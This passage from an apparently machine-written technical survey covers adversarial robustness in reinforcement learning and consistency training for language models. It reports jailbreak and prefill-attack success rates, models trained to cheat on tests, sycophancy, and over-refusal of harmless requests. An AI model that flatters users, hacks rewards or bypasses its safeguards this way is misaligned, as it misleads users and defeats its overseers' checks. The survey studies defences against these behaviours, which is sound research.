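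The researchers also tried training PPO directly on attacked observations, with no penalty. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, this gave a return of 174 or less even when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so attacks that disrupt it early on also leave it with poor experience to learn from.

### Weighing the consequences of a change

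A plain smoothness penalty penalizes a policy as much for switching between two equally good actions as for switching from a good action to a disastrous one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called RADIAL. Its loss is κ·L_nom + (1 − κ)·L_adv, where L_nom is the ordinary loss, L_adv is the adversarial loss, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them.

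RADIAL computes guaranteed limits on the output, so it doesn't need to search for the worst change. If each coordinate of the small policy's input (1, 0) can move by 0.5, the score 2·x₁ + 3·x₂ must lie between −0.5 and 4.5, so P(A) lies between 0.378 and 0.989. Repeating this interval arithmetic layer by layer gives limits for a whole network, but the limits get looser with depth.

In the version for Q-learning, the network estimates each action's Q-value, the expected return from taking it. For each alternative to the chosen action, the adversarial loss multiplies the gap between the two Q-values by the overlap between their intervals. An alternative with the same Q-value as the chosen action therefore adds nothing to the loss, even if a small perturbation can swap the two. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their agents needed two to ten times less computation to train than those of Zhang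 and colleagues, and did better than earlier methods under perturbations up to five times stronger.

Even a small change in action can be disastrous if the environment magnifies it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes next to a bomb. The two policies may be equally smooth, but only the one that stays away from the bomb can afford a small error. Their method, WocaR, trains a second value estimator that predicts return under attack. Its training target at each step is

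r + γ · min over a′ ∈ A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q_wc is the worst-case Q-value, and A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that some allowed misreading of s′ could lead the policy to choose. Guaranteed output limits like RADIAL's supply a slightly larger version of that set, so there is no attacker to train. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value as well as a high ordinary one, and a smoothness term counts most in states where the choice of action matters most. In the Walker environment, Liang and colleagues report 20% more return under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about half the training data and half the time.

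### A common bound and a self-adjusting weight

Andam and colleagues show that the three methods can all be read as ways of reducing the same quantity, J(π) − J(π_wc). J is expected return, and π_wc is the policy as it behaves under the strongest adversary. For RADIAL, they derive

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −(1/(1 − γ)) · E[A(s, a)] + α_A · E[TV(π, π_wc)].

A(s, a) is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The expectation averages A over states the undisturbed policy visits and actions π_wc takes there, so it measures the damage from worse choices in familiar states. The total variation term covers the damage from reaching unfamiliar states, and it is the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues. The bound for WocaR also contains this term, which would explain why adding the penalty to the other methods had often helped in practice.

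Andam and colleagues also propose a way to set λ, which developers usually choose by trying several values. They maximise return subject to a constraint, for example that an attack may reduce return by no more than 20%. After each round of training, λ rises if the estimated bound exceeds the allowed reduction and falls otherwise. The implementation doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds, because it estimates R from recent experience, drops some terms of the bound, and rescales the gradients.

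They trained policies on three MuJoCo robots and tested each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers trained to reduce the policy's return. Earlier studies had used fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across three families of attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
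| Smoothness, constrained | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + smoothness | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RADIAL + smoothness, constrained | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + smoothness | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
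| WocaR + smoothness, constrained | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the smoothness penalty raised the worst-case return of both RADIAL and WocaR on every robot, as the theory predicts. The poor results for WocaR alone call for caution, because the version tested here omits the smoothness term that Liang and colleagues included.

The case for the constrained versions is weaker. One of them has the best worst-case return on each robot, but which one varies by robot, and returns vary widely between episodes. On Walker2d, the best constrained version's return under one family of attack was 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002, so its lead over WocaR with smoothness could be noise. Andam and colleagues also reported, for each method, the agent from their sweep that did best under attack, which biases every method's results upward. A tighter tolerance did not reliably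 help. With RADIAL on HalfCheetah, allowing a loss of 10% instead of 20% cut the return under one family of attack from 4,680 to 888.

Agents trained with the plain smoothness penalty earned a reward of at least 2,076 on Walker2d under the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2020, and 401 here at the same attack radius. The agents were different, but much of the drop probably comes from stronger and more numerous attackers. Any measured robustness is an upper estimate, because a better search might find a more harmful change to the input.

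### Smooth movement in legged robots

Jerky movement is a problem for robots even without an attacker. To reduce it, some researchers train "Lipschitz-constrained policies" for legged robots, with a penalty on the squared norm of the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the state s. For a policy that adds noise of variance σ² to an average action, this gradient is Jᵀv/σ, where v is the noise in the sampled action divided by σ. Its expected squared norm is ‖J‖²_F/σ². The method is therefore the Jacobian penalty with the random-projection estimator from the previous section, using the robot's exploration noise as the random vector. Despite the name, it constrains the derivative only at the states the robot visits.

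Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) write in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that researchers first tried to limit sensitivity globally, then switched to local limits because a global limit left the policy too little freedom. They argue that the usual implementation of the local penalty smooths too little because it departs from the theory, and they correct three faults in it. A four-legged robot trained in simulation with the new penalty moved smoothly, used energy efficiently and coped with sudden changes in its target speed.

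### Language models

In 2020, two methods applied the worst-case search to language models by perturbing the embeddings of the prompt. SMART penalises the divergence between the outputs with and without the perturbation, as in the objective above. FreeLB trains the model to give the correct label despite the perturbation. Both were designed to improve accuracy on ordinary language tasks.

Choosing a radius is harder for text than for sensor readings. In the small policy at (1, 0), no change within 0.5 flips the answer, since the worst one leaves P(A) at 0.549. But the user's opinion moves the input by 1, to (1, −1), and does flip it. So a policy can pass a test at radius 0.5 and still agree with whatever the user says. Widening the radius to 1 includes the opinion, but also (0, 0), where there is no evidence and the policy should be undecided.

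Latent adversarial training applies the search to the activations at a layer inside the model. To strengthen refusals, the search finds a bounded change to the activations that makes a harmful response more probable, and the weight update then makes a refusal more probable despite that change. A further loss on ordinary requests discourages the model from refusing everything. The rationale is that many differently worded prompts may lead to similar activations, so the developer need not find the prompts. But the search may reach activations that no prompt produces. If the bound is large, the change can also erase the information that made the request harmful, in which case the update teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

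Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, studied the milder problem of how typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases affect summaries. They argue that a single divergence for a whole response can hide an important change, such as a different medical condition in an otherwise identical summary. Their method splits the response into segments, matches the segments from the clean and altered inputs, and penalises the average change in meaning plus a smoothed maximum that emphasises the segment that changed most. The altered inputs are sampled rather than found by a worst-case search. Another penalty limits the size of the LoRA weights in the attention layers.

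They compared this method with SMART and R3F, an earlier consistency method, on three models. The headline result is for BART, a small text-generation model, on news articles. Altering the input reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, by an average of 0.12% with their method and 0.64% with SMART. They describe this as an 81% smaller drop. However, the changes for the three kinds of alteration were 0.06%, 0.15% and 0.57%, which average 0.26%. The published average seems to let small gains cancel losses, and without that the drop is about 60% smaller than SMART's. Either improvement is small in absolute terms, because SMART's drop was already under 1%.

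SMART's summaries also stayed slightly closer in meaning to those from clean inputs, with an average distance of 0.182 against 0.196. Mistral 7B, the largest model, showed the same split on biomedical papers, where the new method lost less ROUGE-L (7.5% against 12.4% for SMART) but its summaries changed more in meaning (0.553 against 0.488). These figures measure robustness to noisy text, not refusal. They also give little information about task accuracy, because each drop is relative to the model's own score on clean inputs.

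### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Sometimes the loss in performance is unavoidable. Suppose two inputs lie within the radius of each other, and action A is correct for one and action B for the other. If the policy's output distributions on the two inputs differ by at most τ in total variation, its average probability of being right is at most (1 + τ)/2, or 60% when τ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues built an extreme case with three states, in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward once an adversary misreports the state, while a policy that acts at random keeps its reward because it never uses the observation.

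*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests why image classifiers are so easy to fool. One network in the paper had 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% under attack. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the inputs that this network confidently assigns to a class vary along about 3,060 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary along roughly 20 at most. The region of inputs assigned to a class fills so much of the space that it lies close to every picture, which would explain why a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even these were far larger than the set of natural pictures.

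Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy seems to come from how training applies the perturbations. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training pictures that even a very weak attack could push into the wrong class. Reducing the perturbation on these pictures left robustness almost unchanged and could improve ordinary accuracy, while reducing it on the others greatly weakened robustness. They concluded that full-strength perturbations near a class boundary mostly make the boundary needlessly complicated. The method they built on this finding improved both accuracy and robustness compared with other adversarially trained networks, but this does not show that it matches the accuracy of ordinary training.

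In control, the penalty sometimes improved ordinary performance, as on the humanoid. Using DDPG, which trains deterministic policies, Zhang and colleagues raised the return on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540 when there was no attack. They saw such gains on robots with many input variables, where ordinary training is difficult. Smoothness probably helps there because it rules out erratic policies that the training data alone would not exclude. Andam and colleagues, however, found that adding smoothness or the constraint lowered every method's ordinary return on Hopper. Language seems likely to resemble image classification more than walking, since one word can change the correct answer, but Jukić and Šnajder found that mild smoothing can improve performance on language tasks too.

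Training a policy to be robust to one kind of change may make it less robust to another. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared ordinary policies with ones trained with RADIAL or with Zhang and colleagues' method. The ordinary policies were more robust to changes in the brightness, contrast or rotation of the images they observed.

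## Can a model be trained to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt?

Consistency training teaches a model to behave as if irrelevant cues, such as a user's opinion or a fictional frame, were absent from the prompt. The developer chooses which changes to the prompt should make no difference, and the constraint on input sensitivity applies only to those changes. Adversarial training, by contrast, searches only within a small radius of the original input, and adding an opinion or a fictional frame moves the prompt far outside it.

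### From a constraint to a training loss

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define such a method by its source of changes, the quantity that should agree, and the measure of disagreement. The loss is

E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ],

where x is the request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of the wording around it, f is the quantity that should agree, and d is the distance between the two values. Usually τ₁ gives the clean prompt and τ₂ the wrapped one.

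A limit on sensitivity turns into a training loss in a few lines, as Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues showed in *KItCAT* (2026). Let L_clean be the usual loss for predicting each next token of a text, and L_altered the loss for predicting the same tokens after some of the preceding words have changed. The developer minimises L_clean on condition that the average of L_altered − L_clean stays below a tolerance. Adding λ times that difference to the objective gives

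(1 − λ) · L_clean + λ · L_altered.

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. At λ = 1 the clean loss drops out and the developer trains on altered inputs with the original targets, so this form of data augmentation is a special case of a sensitivity penalty. Above 1 the clean loss has a negative weight, and a model can also meet the condition by predicting badly on both versions.

Pulivarthi and colleagues compare their condition to Lipschitz continuity, but their condition limits the average effect of discrete wording changes, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the effect of the worst change of any kind. They used the method to teach models facts from new documents, not to improve alignment. Replacing random words in the training text raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions about the documents from 17.6% to 27.7%.

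### Training on the model's own clean answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced to reduce biases such as sycophancy, resembles the λ = 1 case, with the model's own answer as the target. Irpan and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Collect clean prompts and wrap each one with a cue that should not matter.
2. For jailbreaks, keep only the requests that the model refuses when they are plain and answers when they are wrapped.
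3. Sample an answer y to each clean prompt, using the model's weights as they stand before this training.
4. Fine-tune for one pass over the data, minimising −log π(y | wrapped prompt).

The loss in step 4, averaged over the sampled answers, equals KL(π_old(·|clean) ‖ π(·|wrapped)) plus a constant. BCT therefore reduces the divergence between the model's answers to the wrapped prompt and the old model's answers to the clean prompt. A developer could also penalize this divergence during reinforcement learning.

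BCT can leave a policy sensitive to the user's opinion, as the small policy from the earlier sections shows. With weights of 2 on evidence and 3 on opinion, it gives answer A a probability of 0.881 on the clean prompt and 0.269 on the wrapped one, where the user says B. Gradient descent on the BCT loss raises the evidence weight and lowers the opinion weight by equal amounts until the wrapped prompt also gives 0.881, at weights of 3.5 and 1.5. This is better targeted than the Jacobian penalty, which shrinks both weights, but the opinion still affects the answer, and the probability of A on the clean prompt has risen to 0.971.

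If the training set also contains prompts where the user correctly says A, the only solution is weights of 2 and 0, and the policy ignores the user. In the sycophancy pairs that Irpan and colleagues built, the user always prefers a wrong answer. A large network can fit such pairs in many more ways than this two-weight policy can, but the pairs alone don't determine whether it learns to ignore the user's opinion or to outweigh it.

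Developers can also write the target answers by hand or take them from another model. Irpan and colleagues argue against this because a fixed set of answers becomes outdated when the developer changes the model's response guidelines, and answers from an older, weaker model can make the new model worse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same pairing, but trains a student model given the jailbroken request to match the behaviour of a teacher model given the direct harmful request.

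### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which applies the same idea inside the network. They first tested what perfect agreement between the activations on clean and wrapped prompts would achieve. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, on clean prompts. They then ran it on wrapped prompts while replacing the residual stream at every layer and prompt position with the values from the clean run. With this patching, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%.

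The 86% is close to the most that ignoring the user's opinion could achieve. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these four-option questions wrong when the user gives no opinion, so if its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one about 13% of the time. Overwriting every activation is also nearly the same as giving the model the clean prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether training can produce the same effect. The single-layer result is more informative because it suggests that the opinion affects the answer through many layers.

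ACT's loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖ h_{t,l}(wrapped; θ) − sg( h_{t,l}(clean; θ₀) ) ‖².

Here h is the residual-stream vector, θ is the weights being trained and θ₀ is the initial weights. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the clean activations as constants, so training moves the wrapped activations towards the clean ones instead of moving both towards a point in between. The loss covers only the prompt, so ACT needs no sampled answers.

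In initial experiments, matching activations at all positions led to divergent behaviour. Irpan and colleagues then matched activations only over the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. If the user's opinion comes before the question, that run includes the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the run can shrink to the single token that closes the prompt. This made ACT less effective against such jailbreaks, though it still reduced them.

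### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model from Google. Baselines included supervised fine-tuning on "stale" answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the answer to the clean prompt relative to the model's answer to the wrapped one. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, then its accuracy on unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

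| Model | No training | Stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
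| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT both reduced sycophancy by around ten points or more, usually without loss of accuracy. On Gemini, which was much less sycophantic to begin with, BCT reduced sycophancy by about three points. ACT's 0.7-point reduction was within the margin of error, and ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. ACT also fell well short of the patching test. On Gemma 2 2B, it reached 64%, about two-fifths of the way from the untrained model's score to the patched model's.

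For jailbreaks, the researchers trained on 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They tested on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The stale answers came from the previous generation of the same model family.

| Model and method | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
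|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Stale answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Stale answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
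| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful ClearHarm attacks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this to how they chose among training runs. They expect that the standard practice of adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data would fix it, but they did not test this. The two harmless test sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the responses. In a sample of disputed cases, the researchers agreed with its judgments 91% of the time for unsafe answers and 79% of the time for refusals.

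ACT was gentler and less effective on these two models. It worked much better on Gemma 2 27B, where it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% with no loss on harmless requests.

The case for fresh answers is also weaker here than for sycophancy. Training on stale answers left Gemini more helpful than BCT did, and on Gemma 3 4B it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks to 3.9%, against 33.7% for BCT. However, it gave slightly lower MMLU accuracy than BCT on all three models compared. How outdated the older model is probably matters, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was much further behind Gemini 2.5 Flash than Gemini 2.0 Flash was.

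The two methods change the network differently. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts agree but moved its activations on those prompts further apart. ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. A policy's outputs can therefore become less sensitive to a cue while its internal state becomes more sensitive. On Gemini, combining the methods gave an average attack success rate of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% for BCT alone.

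Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might ignore too much. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar problem in its title, that the model follows cues less without learning which ones deserve attention. The small policy with weights of 2 and 0 has this problem because it resists a user who is wrong but also ignores a user who is right when it has no evidence of its own.

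### Other places to enforce agreement

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* adds two internal quantities that a developer can match. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares activations inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network in each transformer layer that processes each token separately after the attention step. It uses cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is always finite.

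The researchers trained only LoRA corrections to the attention weights and switched them off to compute the clean reference. MLPCT therefore leaves the MLP unchanged and has to alter the information that reaches it. The choice of distance made a large difference on Gemma 3 4B, where cosine distance cut the effect of a suggested answer by 87% and a squared distance between vectors scaled to equal length cut it by 33%.

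Sycophancy here means how much the probability of an answer rises when the user suggests it. The table gives the share of that rise left after training, averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

| Method | What should agree | Measure of disagreement | Left on held-out biases | Left on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Answers | Cross-entropy | 78% | 95% |
| ACT | Residual stream | Squared distance | 4% | 3% |
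| MLPCT | MLP activations | Cosine distance | 19% | 10% |
| AttCT | Attention weights | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 2% | 9% |

The internal methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, but they helped much less on a different sycophancy test from Anthropic. The rate of sycophantic answers on that test fell from 90% to between 80% and 84%, and a model with no sycophancy would score 50%. The training seems mainly to have taught the models to ignore suggested answers to multiple-choice questions.

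BCT's poor results in this later study conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found it about as good as ACT on sycophancy. The conflict is sharper for jailbreaks. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut ClearHarm attack success from 76.4% to 11.0% in Irpan and colleagues' tests, but attack success went from 49% to 51% in the later study. The two studies used different wrappers and different amounts of training. The later one used 500 optimiser steps on the 65 to 175 requests per model that passed its filter, which may have been too little training for BCT, so its ranking of the methods is weak evidence about which is best.

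AttCT reduced the average success of ClearHarm attacks from 35% to 27%. However, it raised attack success from 6% to 27% on Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before training. The paper contradicts itself on whether the researchers ran ACT on jailbreaks.

### Four more kinds of cue

The study also covers four settings beyond sycophancy and jailbreaks. In one, the prompt contains up to 32 biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure, each harmless alone, and the model starts to answer as that figure. With 32 facts, a Gemma model adopted harmful personas in 93% of answers. After BCT on 200 examples about Hitler, it adopted none of the 44 personas tested, including benign ones such as Ada Lovelace. Training on Gandhi instead gave the same result. Developers may or may not want a model to reject benign personas too. MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting personas,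 but its answers under benign personas dropped from 90 to 60 on an alignment score given by a judging model. AttCT and ACT only partly reduced adoption.

A prefill attack supplies the first words of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. BCT reduced the resulting rise in compliance from 52 to 0 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to 0 on Gemma 3 27B. Methods that penalise differences in internal activations, such as ACT, cannot work here in their basic form. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the added words do not change the activations on the prompt, and there is no difference to penalise. However, a loss of zero does not explain why the rise on Gemma was 80 points after ACT.

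The activation-level methods also made the model worse in the frustration setting, where a simulated user rejects every answer for 20 turns and Gemma 3 27B's replies read as increasingly distressed. On ordinary chat requests, a judging model rated 62.4% of the final answers as highly distressed before training. This share fell to 0% after BCT but rose to 89.6% after ACT, 88.8% after MLPCT and 84.8% after AttCT. Generic instruction fine-tuning raised it to 78.4%, so part of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general.

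The researchers offer a plausible reason for the failure. A jailbreak wrapper surrounds a request that also appears in the clean prompt, so the two versions share tokens to compare. In the frustration setting, the clean prompt is only the original question, while the cue is a whole conversation with no matching tokens in the clean prompt. BCT doesn't need matching tokens because it trains the model directly on the calm answer. Another model had rewritten some of the model's calm answers to fit the tone of the conversation.

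The last setting involves inoculation prompting, a safety technique for when developers must fine-tune on data that contains bad behaviour. They can add a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that describes the behaviour, so that the model ties it to the prompt. Restoring the prompt later brings the behaviour back in 28.9% to 40.4% of answers across three models. BCT on fewer than 200 answers that the model gave without the prompt reduced this rate to near zero, and most paraphrases of the prompt also stopped triggering the behaviour. An additional round of ordinary instruction training reduced the rate only partly.

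### Does training on one cue help with others?

The researchers tested three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B, each on cues it had not been trained on. BCT trained on jailbreaks cut the effect of a suggested answer to 42% of its original size, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. It also reduced the average frustration score on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81 on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggest that the model learned to resist confident but misleading context. That is hard to accept, because jailbreaks still succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 49% before training.

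All three versions reduced prefill attacks, whatever their training data, as expected if any fine-tuning helps a little. The comparison lacks a version with generic fine-tuning, which would show whether this explains the reduction.

Training on one cue sometimes made the model's behavior worse on others. Training with MLPCT on sycophancy raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. After BCT on frustration, the model behaved better when persona facts came before the question, but its alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after the question. The main text reports that jailbreak success rose from 49% to 87% after that training, but the appendix gives 87% as the *refusal* rate, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

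Alternating or chaining the two best methods on each of three models rarely beat using the better one alone. In Gemma 3 4B, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT shift the activations in similar directions, which may explain why a second internal method adds little to the first.

### Comparison with data augmentation

If training on altered inputs already acts as a sensitivity penalty, an explicit consistency term may add little. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested this for differences in wording. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from tasks absent from the training data. Each dataset came with several templates, which are different phrasings of the same task.

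Plain fine-tuning used one template per dataset. The augmentation strategies used all the templates and differed in how they grouped examples for each weight update. The researchers also tested PPCL, which penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs for two phrasings of the same prompt, and CoIN, a contrastive method that trains the model to represent equivalent prompts similarly and prompts that only look alike differently.

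The most reliable strategy was to give each batch a single template and vary the template between batches. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the ROUGE-L score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. PPCL and CoIN mostly matched or trailed the simple strategies. Exceptions included CoIN achieving the best average score on Qwen3 8B and PPCL the best classification accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Every method left a gap of 40–57% between the best and worst templates.

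PPCL penalises divergence between phrasings, and on both Llama models it gave the smallest divergence for tasks like those in training. On new tasks the advantage disappeared, and on Llama 3.2 1B PPCL became the worst of the multi-template methods. Training on varied templates had already cut the divergence by a factor of two to five on familiar tasks, so the penalty added little. Similarly, in the sycophancy results, consistency was near-perfect on the kind of change used in training but much lower on a different test.

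In the same comparison, putting every phrasing of an example into the same batch narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates' scores, but mainly by lowering the best scores. The updates from the different phrasings had opposite signs on 57–64% of the weights.

Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the strength of the added penalties for each model, and they did not test BCT or ACT. Their tasks also had correct answers, which a developer can reuse for every phrasing. BCT is most useful when no such answers exist, because it trains on the model's own response to the clean prompt instead. It is a form of data augmentation because it adds no divergence term to ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence against added penalties therefore does not count against it.

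### Why these results do not measure reward hacking

Irpan and colleagues and the transformer-stack study both counted bad answers to fixed prompts after training. Reward hacking appears during reinforcement learning, as a gap that opens between the reward the policy is optimising and the intended reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produced it by training models on deliberately biased rewards, such as ones that favour self-praise. After a certain point, the biased reward kept rising while the reward without the bias stalled or fell.

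Neither consistency study optimised a reward, so neither could observe such a gap. They also didn't test whether a model that had learned to ignore a user's opinion would keep doing so under a proxy reward that favours agreement. Africa and Mani found that the consistency methods that reduced reward hacking also made sycophancy worse.

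## What happens when a model's existing faults are made consistent?

A model that makes the same mistake on every prompt is perfectly consistent. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of a request for feedback on a weak poem. The model flatters the poet on seven of them and points out the poem's problems on the other three. The developer then trains the model towards its majority answer until it flatters on all ten. The KL divergence between its answers to any two versions is now zero, so its input sensitivity is as low as it can be, but flattery has risen from 70% to 100%. If the model had started at 30%, the same training would have removed the flattery.

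A policy with low sensitivity can therefore behave well or badly, depending on where its training targets come from. BCT and ACT train a model to treat a wrapped prompt as it already treats the clean one, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this teaches no new good behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute asked what happens when the model already has a fault before consistency training.

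### Models with deliberate faults

They built 108 "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers give a fault on purpose in order to study it. Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B) received each of four faults with five random seeds. Two versions of Llama 3.1 70B received each fault once. Fine-tuning on a small dataset produced each fault:

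- *Reward hacking.* The model learned from examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks, such as hard-coding the answers to a test or choosing the most lenient grader.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. The narrow data was risky financial advice, and the test was 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- *Spurious correlation.* In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive. The test reviews reversed the pattern.
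- *Sycophancy.* The model saw about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. In the test the user was wrong, for example by suggesting 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6.

As in the previous section's studies, no model optimised a proxy reward, so the reward hacking here is imitated cheating.

Africa and Mani then made the faulty models more consistent using seven methods. In five, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers to new prompts. The other two were ACT and BCT. The table gives the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

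| Method | Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average rate before* | | *76.1%* | *18.0%* | *40.3%* | *77.6%* |
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers generated in different ways, as ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
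| Multi-view | The ordinary answer, if it agrees with a step-by-step or JSON version | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | An answer preceded by the model's own score for it | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | Output on the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
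| Greedy self-training (control) | One answer, taking the most probable token at each step | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Across all seven methods and all model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25%, and spurious correlation in 50%, as chance would give. (The text of the paper gives a total of 602 runs, but the totals by fault add up to 682, apparently because the text counts 80 runs of ACT and BCT where the tables have 160.)

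Only ACT and BCT directly constrain input sensitivity. Multi-view training checks agreement between answer formats. The other methods mostly act on the variation between answers to the same prompt, which is different from input sensitivity. For example, a model that flatters 70% of the time regardless of the prompt has no input sensitivity, even though its answers to any one prompt vary.

### How solid are the changes?

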